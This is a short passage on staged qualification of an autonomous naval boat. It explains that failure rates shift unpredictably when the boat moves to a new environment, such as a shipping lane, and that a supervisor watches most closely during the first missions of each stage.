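Staged qualification changes the environment on purpose. When the boat leaves its closed square for a shipping lane, its failure rate will probably jump by an amount that can't be predicted from the old curve. The navy should start a new curve for each stage. The supervisor needs to watch most closely during the first few dozen missions of each stage, when the new curve is still too short to use.
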